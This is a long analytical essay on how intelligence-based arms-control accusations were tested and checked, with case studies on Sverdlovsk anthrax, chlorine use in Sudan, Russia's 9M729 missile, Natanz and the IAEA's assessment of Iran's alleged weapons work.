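In the spring of 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. Reports from émigrés reached the West that autumn, and American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military biological laboratory in the city. Producing anthrax for weapons there would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate to investigate suspected violations. In March 1980, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

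Some American scientists found this plausible. Contaminated meat can cause anthrax, the disease was common among livestock in the region, and new cases had appeared for about six weeks, which seemed too long for one cloud of spores. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Meselson, who had helped to discredit the yellow rain accusation, wrote that their account was plausible and fitted what was known about the disease, but the Soviet government had selected the data he was judging.

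Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, even though the KGB confiscated the hospital records. They published this evidence with two colleagues in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (1993). All 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which is typical of people who breathe in spores. Swallowed spores mainly damage the gut.

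Meselson's team was able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It published its results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). The researchers had an official list of the dead, drawn up to compensate their families. Guillemin and others interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had lived and worked. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

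The team mapped where patients had probably been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Their homes were more scattered, because some patients worked in the strip but lived elsewhere. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away.

Two further clues dated the exposure to Monday 2 April. Several victims were reservists who had been in the strip only for daytime military classes that began that day. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip on 2 April but not on the other days when the reservists could have been exposed. Bad meat from a single butcher could not explain why the cases lay along the path of that day's wind, though it might have produced a cluster. The late cases also fit this date, since spores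 can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks.

The core of the accusation was therefore correct, but some early reports contained errors, including claims of a thousand or more deaths. The map also did not show what the laboratory was making. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, and the convention permits small quantities for protective research. Evidence of a large Soviet weapons programme came from other sources, including defectors who had worked in it.

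### Why one accusation held and the other failed

The accusations about yellow rain and Sverdlovsk both came from intelligence and from refugees or émigrés, and the American government was confident of both. Expert opinion was also unreliable, since the scientist who was right about yellow rain was at first wrong about Sverdlovsk.

If spores had leaked from Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, the victims should have been downwind of it, with the disease in their lungs. The accusation could easily have failed that test. Defenders of the yellow rain accusation, by contrast, kept adjusting it. They explained the pollen as an additive and the negative tests as the result of decay, and each adjustment made it harder to say what evidence would count against the accusation.

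The pathologists' samples, the compensation list, the airport's weather log and the dead sheep at Sverdlovsk were also independent sources of evidence, so a forger would have had to falsify all of them consistently. In Southeast Asia, the positive tests came from very few laboratories, and the samples came from people who already believed the accusation.

Access helped too, but it came thirteen years late and only because a government had fallen. United Nations experts who investigated yellow rain in 1981 and 1982 could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and their findings were inconclusive. But the accusation also failed because the evidence, which included many samples and witnesses, became weaker when investigators rechecked it.

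### Sudan

On 16 January 2025, the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons and imposed sanctions on its commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. The army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In May, *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025) announced that the State Department had formally determined that the government used chemical weapons in 2024. The United States did not publish the places, the dates or its evidence. Later that year, American delegates told the OPCW only that the conclusion followed "careful study", according to the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*.

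Outsiders had nothing specific to test until the French broadcaster France 24 published an investigation on 9 October 2025. It used videos and photographs that had been circulating since September 2024, four months before the American accusation. They showed yellow-green clouds and industrial chlorine containers at the Garri military base on 5 September and the nearby al-Jaili oil refinery on 13 September, both then held by the RSF. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) called this the first public evidence to corroborate the American claim. The organisation did its own check of where the videos were filmed and asked the United States to publish its evidence.

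The journalists then traced one container by its serial number to an Indian exporter, which had shipped it to Port Sudan in August 2024. The exporter said it was only for treating drinking water, according to The Standard's *Sudan army used chlorine twice in Khartoum area attacks in 2024* (2025). The Sudanese importer had links to the army, and France 24 found no sign that the containers were meant for water plants, as quoted in Human Rights Without Frontiers' *France 24 proves SAF use of chemical weapons in Sudan’s civil war* (2025).

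The purchase is weak evidence, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes, because Sudan badly needs chlorine to treat water. About 17 million people there lack safe drinking water (Kimball 2026, *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*). Stronger evidence is that a container from this shipment was found on territory held by the army's enemy, the RSF, damaged as if it had fallen from an aircraft. The RSF has drones but has not shown that it has aircraft able to drop such containers. Staging remains possible because RSF supporters supplied much of the footage, and no independent body has examined a container.

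On 5 September 2026, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported on leaked Sudanese military messages, videos and documents. These described a secret project that took chlorine from water supplies, tested bombs in the desert and stored nearly 300 munitions. The *Post*'s digital forensics experts found no sign of manipulation in the audio and main images, according to Infobae's *Documentos revelan un presunto arsenal de armas químicas en Sudán* (2026).

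Some of the figures can be checked. The alleged head of the project wrote that 20 imported cylinders would fill 1,100 bombs, each with about 33 pounds (15 kilograms) of chlorine. That means

1,100 × 15 kg ÷ 20 = 825 kg per cylinder

which is close to the 900 kilograms or so in the large drums that water plants commonly use. The figures are therefore realistic, but a careful forger could have done the same sum.

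Both newspapers relied on material from unnamed Middle Eastern officials, which suggests a common source, so their reports should not count as two confirmations. They may not be independent of the American finding either. According to Khaleej Times' *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* article, American officials had used some of the dossier's images in their January 2025 assessment. The unnamed supplier may also have an interest in the war, since Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey back the army, while Western security officials say the United Arab Emirates backs the RSF.

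The dossier also differs from France 24's reporting on the type of weapon. It describes small, purpose-built bombs, whereas the journalists found large industrial containers at the refinery. The army might have used both. The mismatch suggests that nobody wrote the dossier simply to fit the earlier videos, but it also means the dossier does not fully explain the best public evidence.

Former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them separately described a military aircraft, barrel-like objects and fumes at the refinery, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The officials found the accounts credible but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a weapon, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). Mark Albon, a former head of investigations for the UN-backed inquiry in Syria, called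 the evidence for the refinery attack "a very strong circumstantial case" in The National's *Ex-investigators have 'every reason to believe’ chemical weapons used in Sudan* (2026). Lennie Phillips, another former OPCW investigator, thought the images of bomb-making were consistent with a weapons programme but not enough to show use, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026).

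Sudan called the accusation baseless and complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW. In July 2026 its national committee reported that it had found no material, technical or documentary evidence at the locations it examined. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the government also says it invited American experts to investigate and received no reply. The committee's finding is weak evidence of innocence because the government was investigating itself. If a letter in the leaked dossier is genuine, the committee's advisers included the alleged head of the bomb project.

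A second round of American sanctions took effect on 20 July 2026. In November Sudan failed to keep its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council beyond May 2027. Several states had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step than a challenge inspection, but the OPCW had made no finding of its own. On 24 November its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that "no detailed information has been shared with the Secretariat", according to allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). She asked governments with evidence to submit it, confidentially if they needed to.

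Investigators could still learn something from the refinery clinic's records, if they survive, and from the workers who fell ill. The containers would be more useful, because laboratories could test their paint and valves as they did with the Kafr Zeita cylinder. But someone would first have to find the containers and establish where they have been since September 2024.

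## Making the case public without exposing the source

The United States accused Sudan without publishing a place or a date, which protected its source but gave outsiders nothing to test. Accusers usually have to reveal more if they want other countries to act, but the methods that let outsiders check the most tend to put the source at greatest risk.

### The choices and their costs

The safest method is a closed briefing, in which the accuser shows its evidence to an inspectorate, a few allies or the accused state. The audience can ask questions and may see original material. Other governments learn only that the audience was convinced, and each additional participant makes a leak more likely.

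A written summary can go to many more governments. American agencies write "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a more secret report "without identifying sensitive sources [or] methods", according to an intelligence directive quoted in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). But a summary that is safe to circulate is rarely convincing, because it usually lacks the dates, places and names needed to check the accusation. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book on how states handle sensitive information, Carnegie and Carson say they think removing the details is a poor solution.

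A government can also blur a photograph before releasing it or delay its release. Blurring hides how much the camera can see, but it also removes detail that outsiders need to recognise equipment or spot tampering. Delay can ruin an inspection, as when the United States released its photographs of the Syrian reactor seven months after Israel bombed it.

Releasing sharp pictures quickly can teach the accused state how to avoid detection. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a promise. The following March, the CIA complained in a memorandum quoted by Carnegie and Carson that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

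Commercial satellite images avoid most of this problem. The accuser can give an inspectorate the coordinates and let it buy its own picture. This works only if the sign of a violation is visible from above, and even then the accused may reasonably ask why anyone looked at that site.

Passing the information to journalists or an exile group hides the government's role entirely, but the government then can't control what they add, and readers can't tell where the information came from. The government can also stay silent, which protects the source but may let the violation continue.

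The damage that disclosure does to intelligence collection depends on what the accused can do in response. Carnegie and Carson point out that a state may learn that a satellite is watching its plant but lack the money to move the plant underground. It may also know about the satellite already. By contrast, Carnegie writes in *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* that revealing a cyber capability can quickly make it unusable. Releasing a picture of a large building therefore usually does much less damage than releasing a file copied from a computer inside it.

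### Do governments share more if the IAEA can keep secrets?

Allison Carnegie of Columbia University and Austin Carson of the University of Chicago call the accuser's problem a "disclosure dilemma". A government faces it only if it would gain from exposing a violation but be harmed by how others changed their behaviour in response to what it revealed. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation should handle sensitive information more like a bank vault, using the evidence without circulating it, although scholars usually value such organisations for spreading information.

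In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data on when states disclosed intelligence to the IAEA and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

The result is plausible, and it supports Acton's view that intelligence sharing is critical to verification despite its risks. But there is only one IAEA, so the evidence on its secrecy comes largely from comparing different periods. Over the same decades, the Cold War ended and the agency gained wider access to sites after the 1991 Gulf War. Either change could have encouraged intelligence sharing or discouraged secret plants. A statistical analysis can adjust for such changes but can't easily separate the effects of reforms made at the same time.

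The measures are also hard to interpret. Disclosures to the IAEA are confidential, so researchers can presumably count only those that left some public trace. Fewer suspected facilities could mean that states built fewer or hid them better. An increase in sharing does not show that the shared information was true, since the forged Niger letters also reached the agency privately.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a government can influence whom the agency investigates by choosing which secrets to share, and that other members may never know. Their later book studied the confidentiality practices of 106 international organisations, according to a review in Ethics & International Affairs (2021), so the problem is not limited to nuclear inspections.

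### When publicity weakens a treaty

A government might keep a violation secret even if revealing it would not endanger its source. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that exposing a violation can lead other states to break the same rules. States that thought nearly everyone complied may discover that cheating is common and conclude that they could cheat with little harm to their reputations. A state may also learn that a rival is building a bomb and want one of its own.

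They set this out in a mathematical model with three governments: an enforcer that can see violations, a possible violator, and a neighbour deciding whether to stay in the treaty. The neighbour's choice can be written with three quantities. Let r be what it gains by obeying the rules, w what it would gain from weapons even if nobody else had them, and s the extra security they would give it if the violator had them too. If the neighbour thinks there is a probability p of a hidden violation, it stays in the treaty as long as

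p × s < r − w

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 10, w is 6 and s is 8. The neighbour stays in as long as it thinks p, the chance of a violation, is below 50%. If the enforcer publishes proof, p becomes 1 and the neighbour starts its own programme.

So the enforcer should stay silent only if it can't make the violator stop and the neighbour would break the rules too if it learned the truth. If pressure would work, the enforcer should publish what it knows, because the neighbour will then see the violator give in. Carnegie and Carson checked this prediction against declassified American documents on secret nuclear programmes. They found that American leaders hid violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to prompt other countries to follow, and otherwise shared what they knew.

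In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. US officials knew that publicity would help to organise pressure, but they said nothing publicly. Their silence alone does not show why, since they would have kept quiet whether they wanted to protect the source, avoid a regional arms race or keep a useful friend. The documents are good evidence of what they were thinking.

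Silence can also do more harm over time. If other states realise that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they will assume a higher p whenever it says nothing. Carnegie and Carson accept this, and suggest that a monitor with less freedom to choose what to disclose, such as an international organisation, might help.

In the model, the enforcer also can't publicise a violation that did not happen. The paper says that relaxing this assumption would not change the basic results. But the possibility of a false accusation would matter a great deal to the neighbour. In 2002, the United States made a detailed public case against Iraq that was wrong.

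### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States began complaining privately in 2013 that Russia had broken the treaty. In July 2014 it said publicly that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, without naming the missile or saying when or where the test took place. A meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2016 made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

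The United States gave Russia much more detail than it gave the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department reported that it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designator for the launcher vehicle. It also told Moscow that the accusation was not about the R-500 or the RS-26, two other missiles that Russia might have confused with the one in question.

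On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, a White House official, named the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. A year later the Director of National Intelligence explained how Russia had tested it. The treaty let a state test a longer-range missile from a fixed land-based launcher if it did not intend to base the missile on land, for example if the missile was meant for ships.

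In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats alleged that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could look legal on its own, but together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests this helps explain why Washington had not produced a "smoking gun" earlier, since a picture of either kind of test would not have shown a violation.

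The accusation therefore depended on whether both series of tests used the same missile. Radar or satellites might measure how far each missile flew and photograph the launchers. But Novator, the design bureau, was developing similar cruise missiles, and Coats thought Russia was using those tests as cover. If Russia had fired a ship's missile from the fixed launcher and a short-range one from the vehicle, it would have complied. Coats published no evidence that the missiles were the same, presumably because that was the hardest part to prove without exposing a source.

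| Date | New public information | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Washington alleges a test of a banned cruise missile | Almost nothing |
| November 2017 | Washington names the 9M729 | Whether the name appears in Russian documents or pictures |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the two kinds of test | Whether the alleged scheme would break the treaty, but not whether it happened |
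| January 2019 | Russia displays a launcher and missile container | Their size and appearance, but not the missile's range |

Naming the missile was useful even though it proved nothing by itself. According to Coats, Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Washington published its name. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov appeared to be the first to acknowledge it publicly, on 26 November 2018. Russia insisted that the missile complied with the treaty and accused Washington of inventing the charge to obtain technical information. After that, the missile's existence was no longer in dispute, and the main disagreement was about its range.

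NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding on 4 December 2018. Most of the allies had probably relied on American briefings, so their agreement did not amount to 29 separate confirmations. The Dutch government provided more valuable support by telling its parliament that it could independently confirm the missile's development, but it did not publish its evidence either.

On 23 January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a container for the 9M729 near Moscow and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. They could have learned the container's dimensions, but a missile's range depends on its fuel, engine and weight, which visitors can't measure from outside a closed container. An agreed test flight or an inspection of the missile's fuel tank would have been more informative. The United States announced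 in February that it was withdrawing from the INF Treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019.

Better evidence of the range came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine has an interest in making the claim, but wreckage can be examined. A flight of that length would be far beyond the 480 km range Russia had stated. It would still be weaker evidence of the missile's range in 2015, because Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

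Washington could probably have published more at little extra risk. It had already given Russia the test coordinates, so Moscow would have learned almost nothing new from their release. Private analysts could then have bought archived satellite images of those places and looked for the two types of launcher. Publication might have shown other countries how well the United States can follow a missile test, which is a real drawback. But DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* found that barely any technical details were available even after Coats had spoken, and European voters had to judge the treaty's collapse largely on trust.

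### What the accused should see

Coats complained that Russia had spent five years denying the charge and demanding details to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. An innocent government facing a vague charge would deny it and demand details just as a guilty one would, so the demand is almost no evidence of guilt.

Inspectorates face the same conflict when they question a state on an accuser's behalf. The IAEA wanted Iran to respond to some documents, but their suppliers would not let the agency hand them over. Blix thought that such material needed double-checking and that the IAEA "must not be the prolonged arm of intelligence agencies", according to Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA's use of Information* (2013).

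The accuser can reduce the conflict between making its case and protecting its source by publishing details that a guilty state already knows and that an innocent one could use to clear itself. Hundreds of soldiers and engineers would know the coordinates of a missile test, for example, so publishing them would hardly identify an informant, and an innocent Russia could show what it had really launched there. Quoting a sentence from a meeting of three officials would point to the source, and an innocent government could hardly prove that nobody said it.

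When evidence has to stay secret, an inspectorate could borrow an idea from British courts, which sometimes let a security-cleared lawyer challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who can't see it. Specialists from countries that both sides trust could do the same for an accused state. However, the lawyer usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the accused, and so may not learn of an innocent explanation that only the accused knows. Specialists whom both sides trust would also be hard to find. The arrangement would still be better than having nobody argue the other side, which is roughly what happened inside the CIA over Curveball.

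### Who exposed Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, one near Natanz and the other near Arak. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, Jafarzadeh (2002) placed the Natanz site 40 km south-east of Kashan and said that officials were disguising it as a project to stop the desert spreading. He named a front company, Kala-Electric, gave its address in Tehran and described a dispute with the local governor's office, which had not been told what the project was. He attributed the information to the group's own research and its network inside Iran.

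The Institute for Science and International Security used this information to find the two sites and bought commercial satellite pictures taken that September. On 12 December it judged that Arak was a heavy water plant under construction. The opposition group had said that Natanz was for making nuclear fuel, but the institute thought it was more likely a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. American officials told CNN (2002) that the photographs showed nuclear facilities. The next day the State Department cited "hard evidence" that Iran was building an enrichment plant (*State Department Says Iran Seeking To Develop Nuclear Weapons*, 2002).

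President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz plant on 9 February 2003, and ElBaradei visited it later that month. This confirmed the accusation that Iran was secretly building it. It was less clear whether Iran had broken any rule yet, because its safeguards agreement did not require it to admit inspectors until six months before nuclear material arrived.

In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), Lewis argues that the NCRI merely passed on a leak. He relies mainly on a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs, which reported that American analysts had suspected the two sites for about a year, based on satellite images and purchase records. The United States had given the IAEA the coordinates around the middle of 2002, and a few of the agency's staff had then examined commercial satellite images. Lewis suspects that somebody leaked the information to the NCRI at about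 the same time, and that the group garbled the site's purpose.

American officials gave different public accounts of how the Natanz plant had come to light. President Bush said in March 2005 that a dissident group had pointed it out to the world. But George Tenet, his former CIA director, had already called it "flat wrong" to say that the group's reports surprised the agencies, according to Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel*. Both statements could be true, because the agencies could have known about the plant without telling the public.

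Other accounts point to Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* describes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the group. In 2025 ProPublica reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group. Its reporters interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials for the article. Those officials would know, but they were anonymous and had a reason to claim credit.

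The press conference doesn't establish whether an intelligence service supplied the information. Company names and an argument with a governor's office sound like details from people in Iran, but an intelligence service could have passed on those people's reports. The mistake about the building's purpose fits either the garbled leak Lewis describes or a builder who hadn't been told what the building was for. On the available evidence, help from an intelligence service seems more likely than not, but the supplier and the extent of the help are uncertain.

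The group's later record gives some reason for caution. After it made accusations about a site at Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, IAEA inspectors visited three locations and took environmental samples, which showed no sign of work with nuclear material. An IAEA official told Kerr in April 2005 that none of the group's subsequent reports had led the agency to conclusive evidence. The Natanz disclosure did not show that the group was generally reliable, especially if someone else had found the site.

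### When the public case hides a secret one

By mid-December 2002, a newspaper reader could have counted four sources on Natanz: the opposition group, a private institute, officials speaking to CNN, and the State Department. If Lewis is right, the information from three of them came from American intelligence, which may also have contributed to the fourth. The institute said its assessments rested on "confidential sources" as well as the photographs, so its correction of the group's mistake could have come from the photographs or from an official who already knew the answer.

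The photograph was independent in a narrower sense. The camera recorded real construction at the site, whoever supplied the address, and a forger could not have altered the copies that other customers might buy. The photograph supported the claim that Iran was building something large there, but gave much weaker support to the claim about centrifuges, which rested partly on the confidential sources. Khatami's admission and ElBaradei's visit confirmed the plant's purpose.

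Hiding an intelligence source behind public evidence can mislead readers even if every published item is true. They may think an analyst found a suspicious site in an open search, when an agency had first discarded a dozen others and given the analyst the most suspicious one. If the public evidence later proves weak, readers may also dismiss an accusation that stronger, secret evidence supports.

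An outside analyst can prevent much of this by saying whether anyone suggested the location, without naming them, and which conclusions the public material supports on its own. An official confirming a story can say whether the government had its own evidence before publication. Such statements reveal that a secret source may exist, but an accused state will almost certainly suspect that already once its hidden building has appeared in the newspapers.

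## The dispute over Iran's alleged weapons work

In 2004 the United States obtained files that appeared to come from a secret Iranian project to fit a nuclear warhead to a missile. IAEA inspectors, already working in Iran after the exposure of the Natanz plant, had found that Iran had experimented with undeclared uranium as far back as the late 1970s and had separated some plutonium. This history made the files more believable, but it also made Iran easy to frame.

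### The files of 2004

The IAEA calls the files the "alleged studies". The annex to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes them as more than a thousand pages of correspondence, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They dealt with a process for making a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new round payload.

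Nobody has published a full history of who held the files. American officials told reporters in 2005 that the files came from a laptop supplied by a contact in Iran. Karsten Voigt, a former German Foreign Ministry official, later told the journalist Gareth Porter that German intelligence had received them from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, the exile movement behind the group that announced the Natanz plant's existence. The movement wants to overthrow the Iranian government, so it had a motive to incriminate Iran.

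The United States told the IAEA about the files in 2005 but limited how the agency could use them. The agency reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. It presented some of the material to Iranian officials that spring, and they replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations named in the documents were real, but called the documents forgeries, mainly citing faults in their form and format.

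Errors of form had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, but an electronic copy offers less to examine. Iran argued that anyone could have altered such files. The real names in them were also weak evidence that the files were authentic, since an intelligence service would know those names.

In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran any link between the green salt work and the missile work, which mattered because each could have had another purpose. It later saw documents that linked them. The supplier may simply have looked harder once it knew what was missing, but that knowledge would also have helped a forger decide what to add.

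The International Atomic Energy Agency had also worked with experts from states that had not supplied the information to determine what the new payload could be. The drawings included a firing system that could detonate the payload in the air, and the experts ruled out any non-nuclear payload designed for this, such as a chemical one. The agency presented the results to member states in February 2008. At a meeting in Tehran that May, Iran agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. After that, the main question was whether the files were genuine.

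Porter pointed to an apparent anachronism in the drawings. They show the Shahab-3's old cone-shaped nose, but Iran flew the missile with a different nose in August 2004 and must have begun designing the new one earlier. A forger who had seen only the old missile would make this mistake. But real engineers working in 2002 and 2003 might also have drawn the old nose, because it was on the missile then in service and the warhead team may not have known about the new one.

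### More than ten states

By November 2011 more than ten member states had given the IAEA information, including travel and financial records and documents on making explosive components. The agency published its analysis as an annex covering 12 areas of alleged work. It found the information "overall, credible" and said it came from "a wide variety of independent sources".

The number of states isn't a reliable count of independent sources. The annex doesn't name the states, and many passages attribute a claim only to "a Member State", so outsiders can't tell whether the states made separate discoveries or passed on the same one, as France and the United States did with the Niger letters.

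The agency's own work is easier to assess. Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on casting enriched uranium metal into hemispheres, which Iran said it had received without asking for it. Pakistan confirmed that an identical document existed in Pakistan. A member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology told agency staff that the network had also supplied design information for a nuclear explosive.

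Staff searched the scientific literature and found Iranian papers on how neutrons move and how to model explosions. They also traced attempts to buy high-speed cameras, fast electronic switches and neutron sources. All of these have ordinary uses. The objection raised about Iraq's aluminium tubes also applies to the equipment, since a country with a large conventional arms industry would want much of it anyway.

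The agency admitted that it understood events before the end of 2003 much better than later ones. According to member states, senior officials ordered a halt to the project, known in the files as the AMAD Plan, late that year. Some work allegedly continued, including the computer modelling that the graph leaked in 2012 was supposedly part of. Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, called the findings "particularly troubling" but thought the agency's knowledge still had gaps.

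### The detonation system, strand by strand

An implosion bomb uses high explosive to squeeze a metal core. An ordinary detonator starts the explosion at one point, and the wave spreads outwards, whereas a bomb needs a wave that closes in on the core from all sides at once. A detonation wave travels at roughly 8 kilometres per second, so

8 km per second × 1 microsecond = 8 millimetres

and detonators that fire a microsecond apart produce waves that are 8 millimetres out of step. The IAEA alleged that Iran had worked on fast detonators called exploding bridgewires and on "multipoint initiation", a technique for setting off an explosive charge over its whole surface at nearly the same moment.

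Evidence outside the files soon supported the claim about detonators. Iran told the agency in 2008 that it had developed them for civil and conventional military uses and had fired two or three within about a microsecond of one another. Two Iranian researchers had presented papers on the subject at conferences in 2005.

The remaining dispute was about why Iran wanted the detonators. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran said that its Defence Ministry had wanted safer detonators to prevent accidents, and listed five accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not appear to involve a detonator. It also said that its oil industry had wanted the detonators for deep boreholes from about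 2007. The agency accepted that the industry uses them this way, but a need that arose in about 2007 could not explain work done in 2002.

In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency said that exploding bridgewire detonators had few non-nuclear uses. By 2015 it acknowledged that their civilian and conventional military use was growing. This makes Iran's work on them weaker evidence of a weapons program, because a state with no interest in a bomb becomes more likely to develop them.

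A member state supplied the allegation about multipoint initiation. The agency independently confirmed the design's existence and country of origin, and nuclear-weapon states said that some of their weapons used it. That showed the design was real, but not that Iran had it. In its 2008 reply, Iran said it did not understand the subject.

In 2015 Iran showed inspectors several devices it called ring wave generators, including some it had filled with explosive and fired. It said it had needed multipoint initiation for conventional weapons since the mid-1990s and had also tried a cylindrical version. It still denied any work on a hemispherical one, the shape that would matter most for a bomb. Iran's change of account is strong evidence that it had the technology and had hidden it. But states also hide conventional weapons work, so the concealment is weaker evidence of what the technology was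 for.

Only intelligence supported the most serious claim, that Iran set off a large hemispherical charge in 2003 and recorded the result with optical fibres and a high-speed camera. The IAEA noted that the charge would have fitted the redesigned missile nose. This match would be good corroboration if the information about the charge and the information about the nose came from separate sources, but the agency did not identify the sources.

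The agency also changed its account of where the test took place. In 2011 it placed the test "in the region of Marivan", a town near the Iraqi border, and in 2014 Iran offered to let inspectors visit that region. In 2015 the agency said the test had taken place at a location called "Marivan", not in the region. Iran's later comments on the site refer to a bunker at Abadeh, roughly 770 km from the town. If inspectors had accepted the 2014 offer, they would probably have found nothing, and Iran could have presented their visit as disproving the accusation.

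### The foreign expert and the chamber at Parchin

The annex also described a foreign expert who had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Journalists soon identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian who had worked at a Soviet weapons laboratory. The agency confirmed from three sources, including Danilenko himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. He was ostensibly helping to make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when certain explosives go off in a closed chamber. He also lectured on the physics of explosions.

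Danilenko told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist. His diamond work would explain his visit, his lectures and any interest in explosion chambers, even if Iran had no weapons programme. His earlier career gave him the knowledge to help with a bomb, but the agency published no direct evidence that he did.

According to the IAEA, Iran installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex near Tehran in 2000 and put up a building around it. Member states said it was for "hydrodynamic" experiments, in which explosives compress a substitute for the bomb's core. The agency concluded from publications by the foreign expert and other evidence that the cylinder could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of explosives.

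Robert Kelley, an American who had worked on nuclear weapons and led IAEA inspections in Iraq, rejected this account in an interview with Inter Press Service. He argued that a bomb contains far more explosive than the chamber could hold, and that engineers do such experiments outdoors on firing tables.

The agency's wording partly answers the objection about size, because it said the chamber suited tests of a hemispherical charge, which would need only half as much explosive as a whole device. Smaller scale models would need even less. The point about outdoor tests is harder to answer, since by the agency's own account Iran carried out its large hemispherical test at an outdoor site elsewhere. The agency explained that a closed chamber could prevent nuclear material from contaminating the surroundings.

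Iran's own explanation was also a problem for critics. If the chamber had made nanodiamonds, Iran could have said so, but it said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. It disputed the satellite evidence of a cylinder and produced an aerial photograph. The agency then obtained new images from several sources, including a commercial one, and these supported the finding that a large cylindrical object was there in the summer of 2000.

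Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but the areas they picked from satellite images did not include this building. The agency asked for access to the building in February 2012 and had to wait until September 2015. In the meantime, commercial images showed Iran shrouding the building, replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground around them. Large amounts of liquid also ran out of the building.

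Amano visited on 20 September 2015 and saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. Iranian staff took the samples under an arrangement with the agency, which said it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had kept custody of them. The laboratories found none of the explosive chemicals that long-term storage should have left, but they did find two particles of processed natural uranium. The agency considered these too few to indicate a connection with nuclear material.

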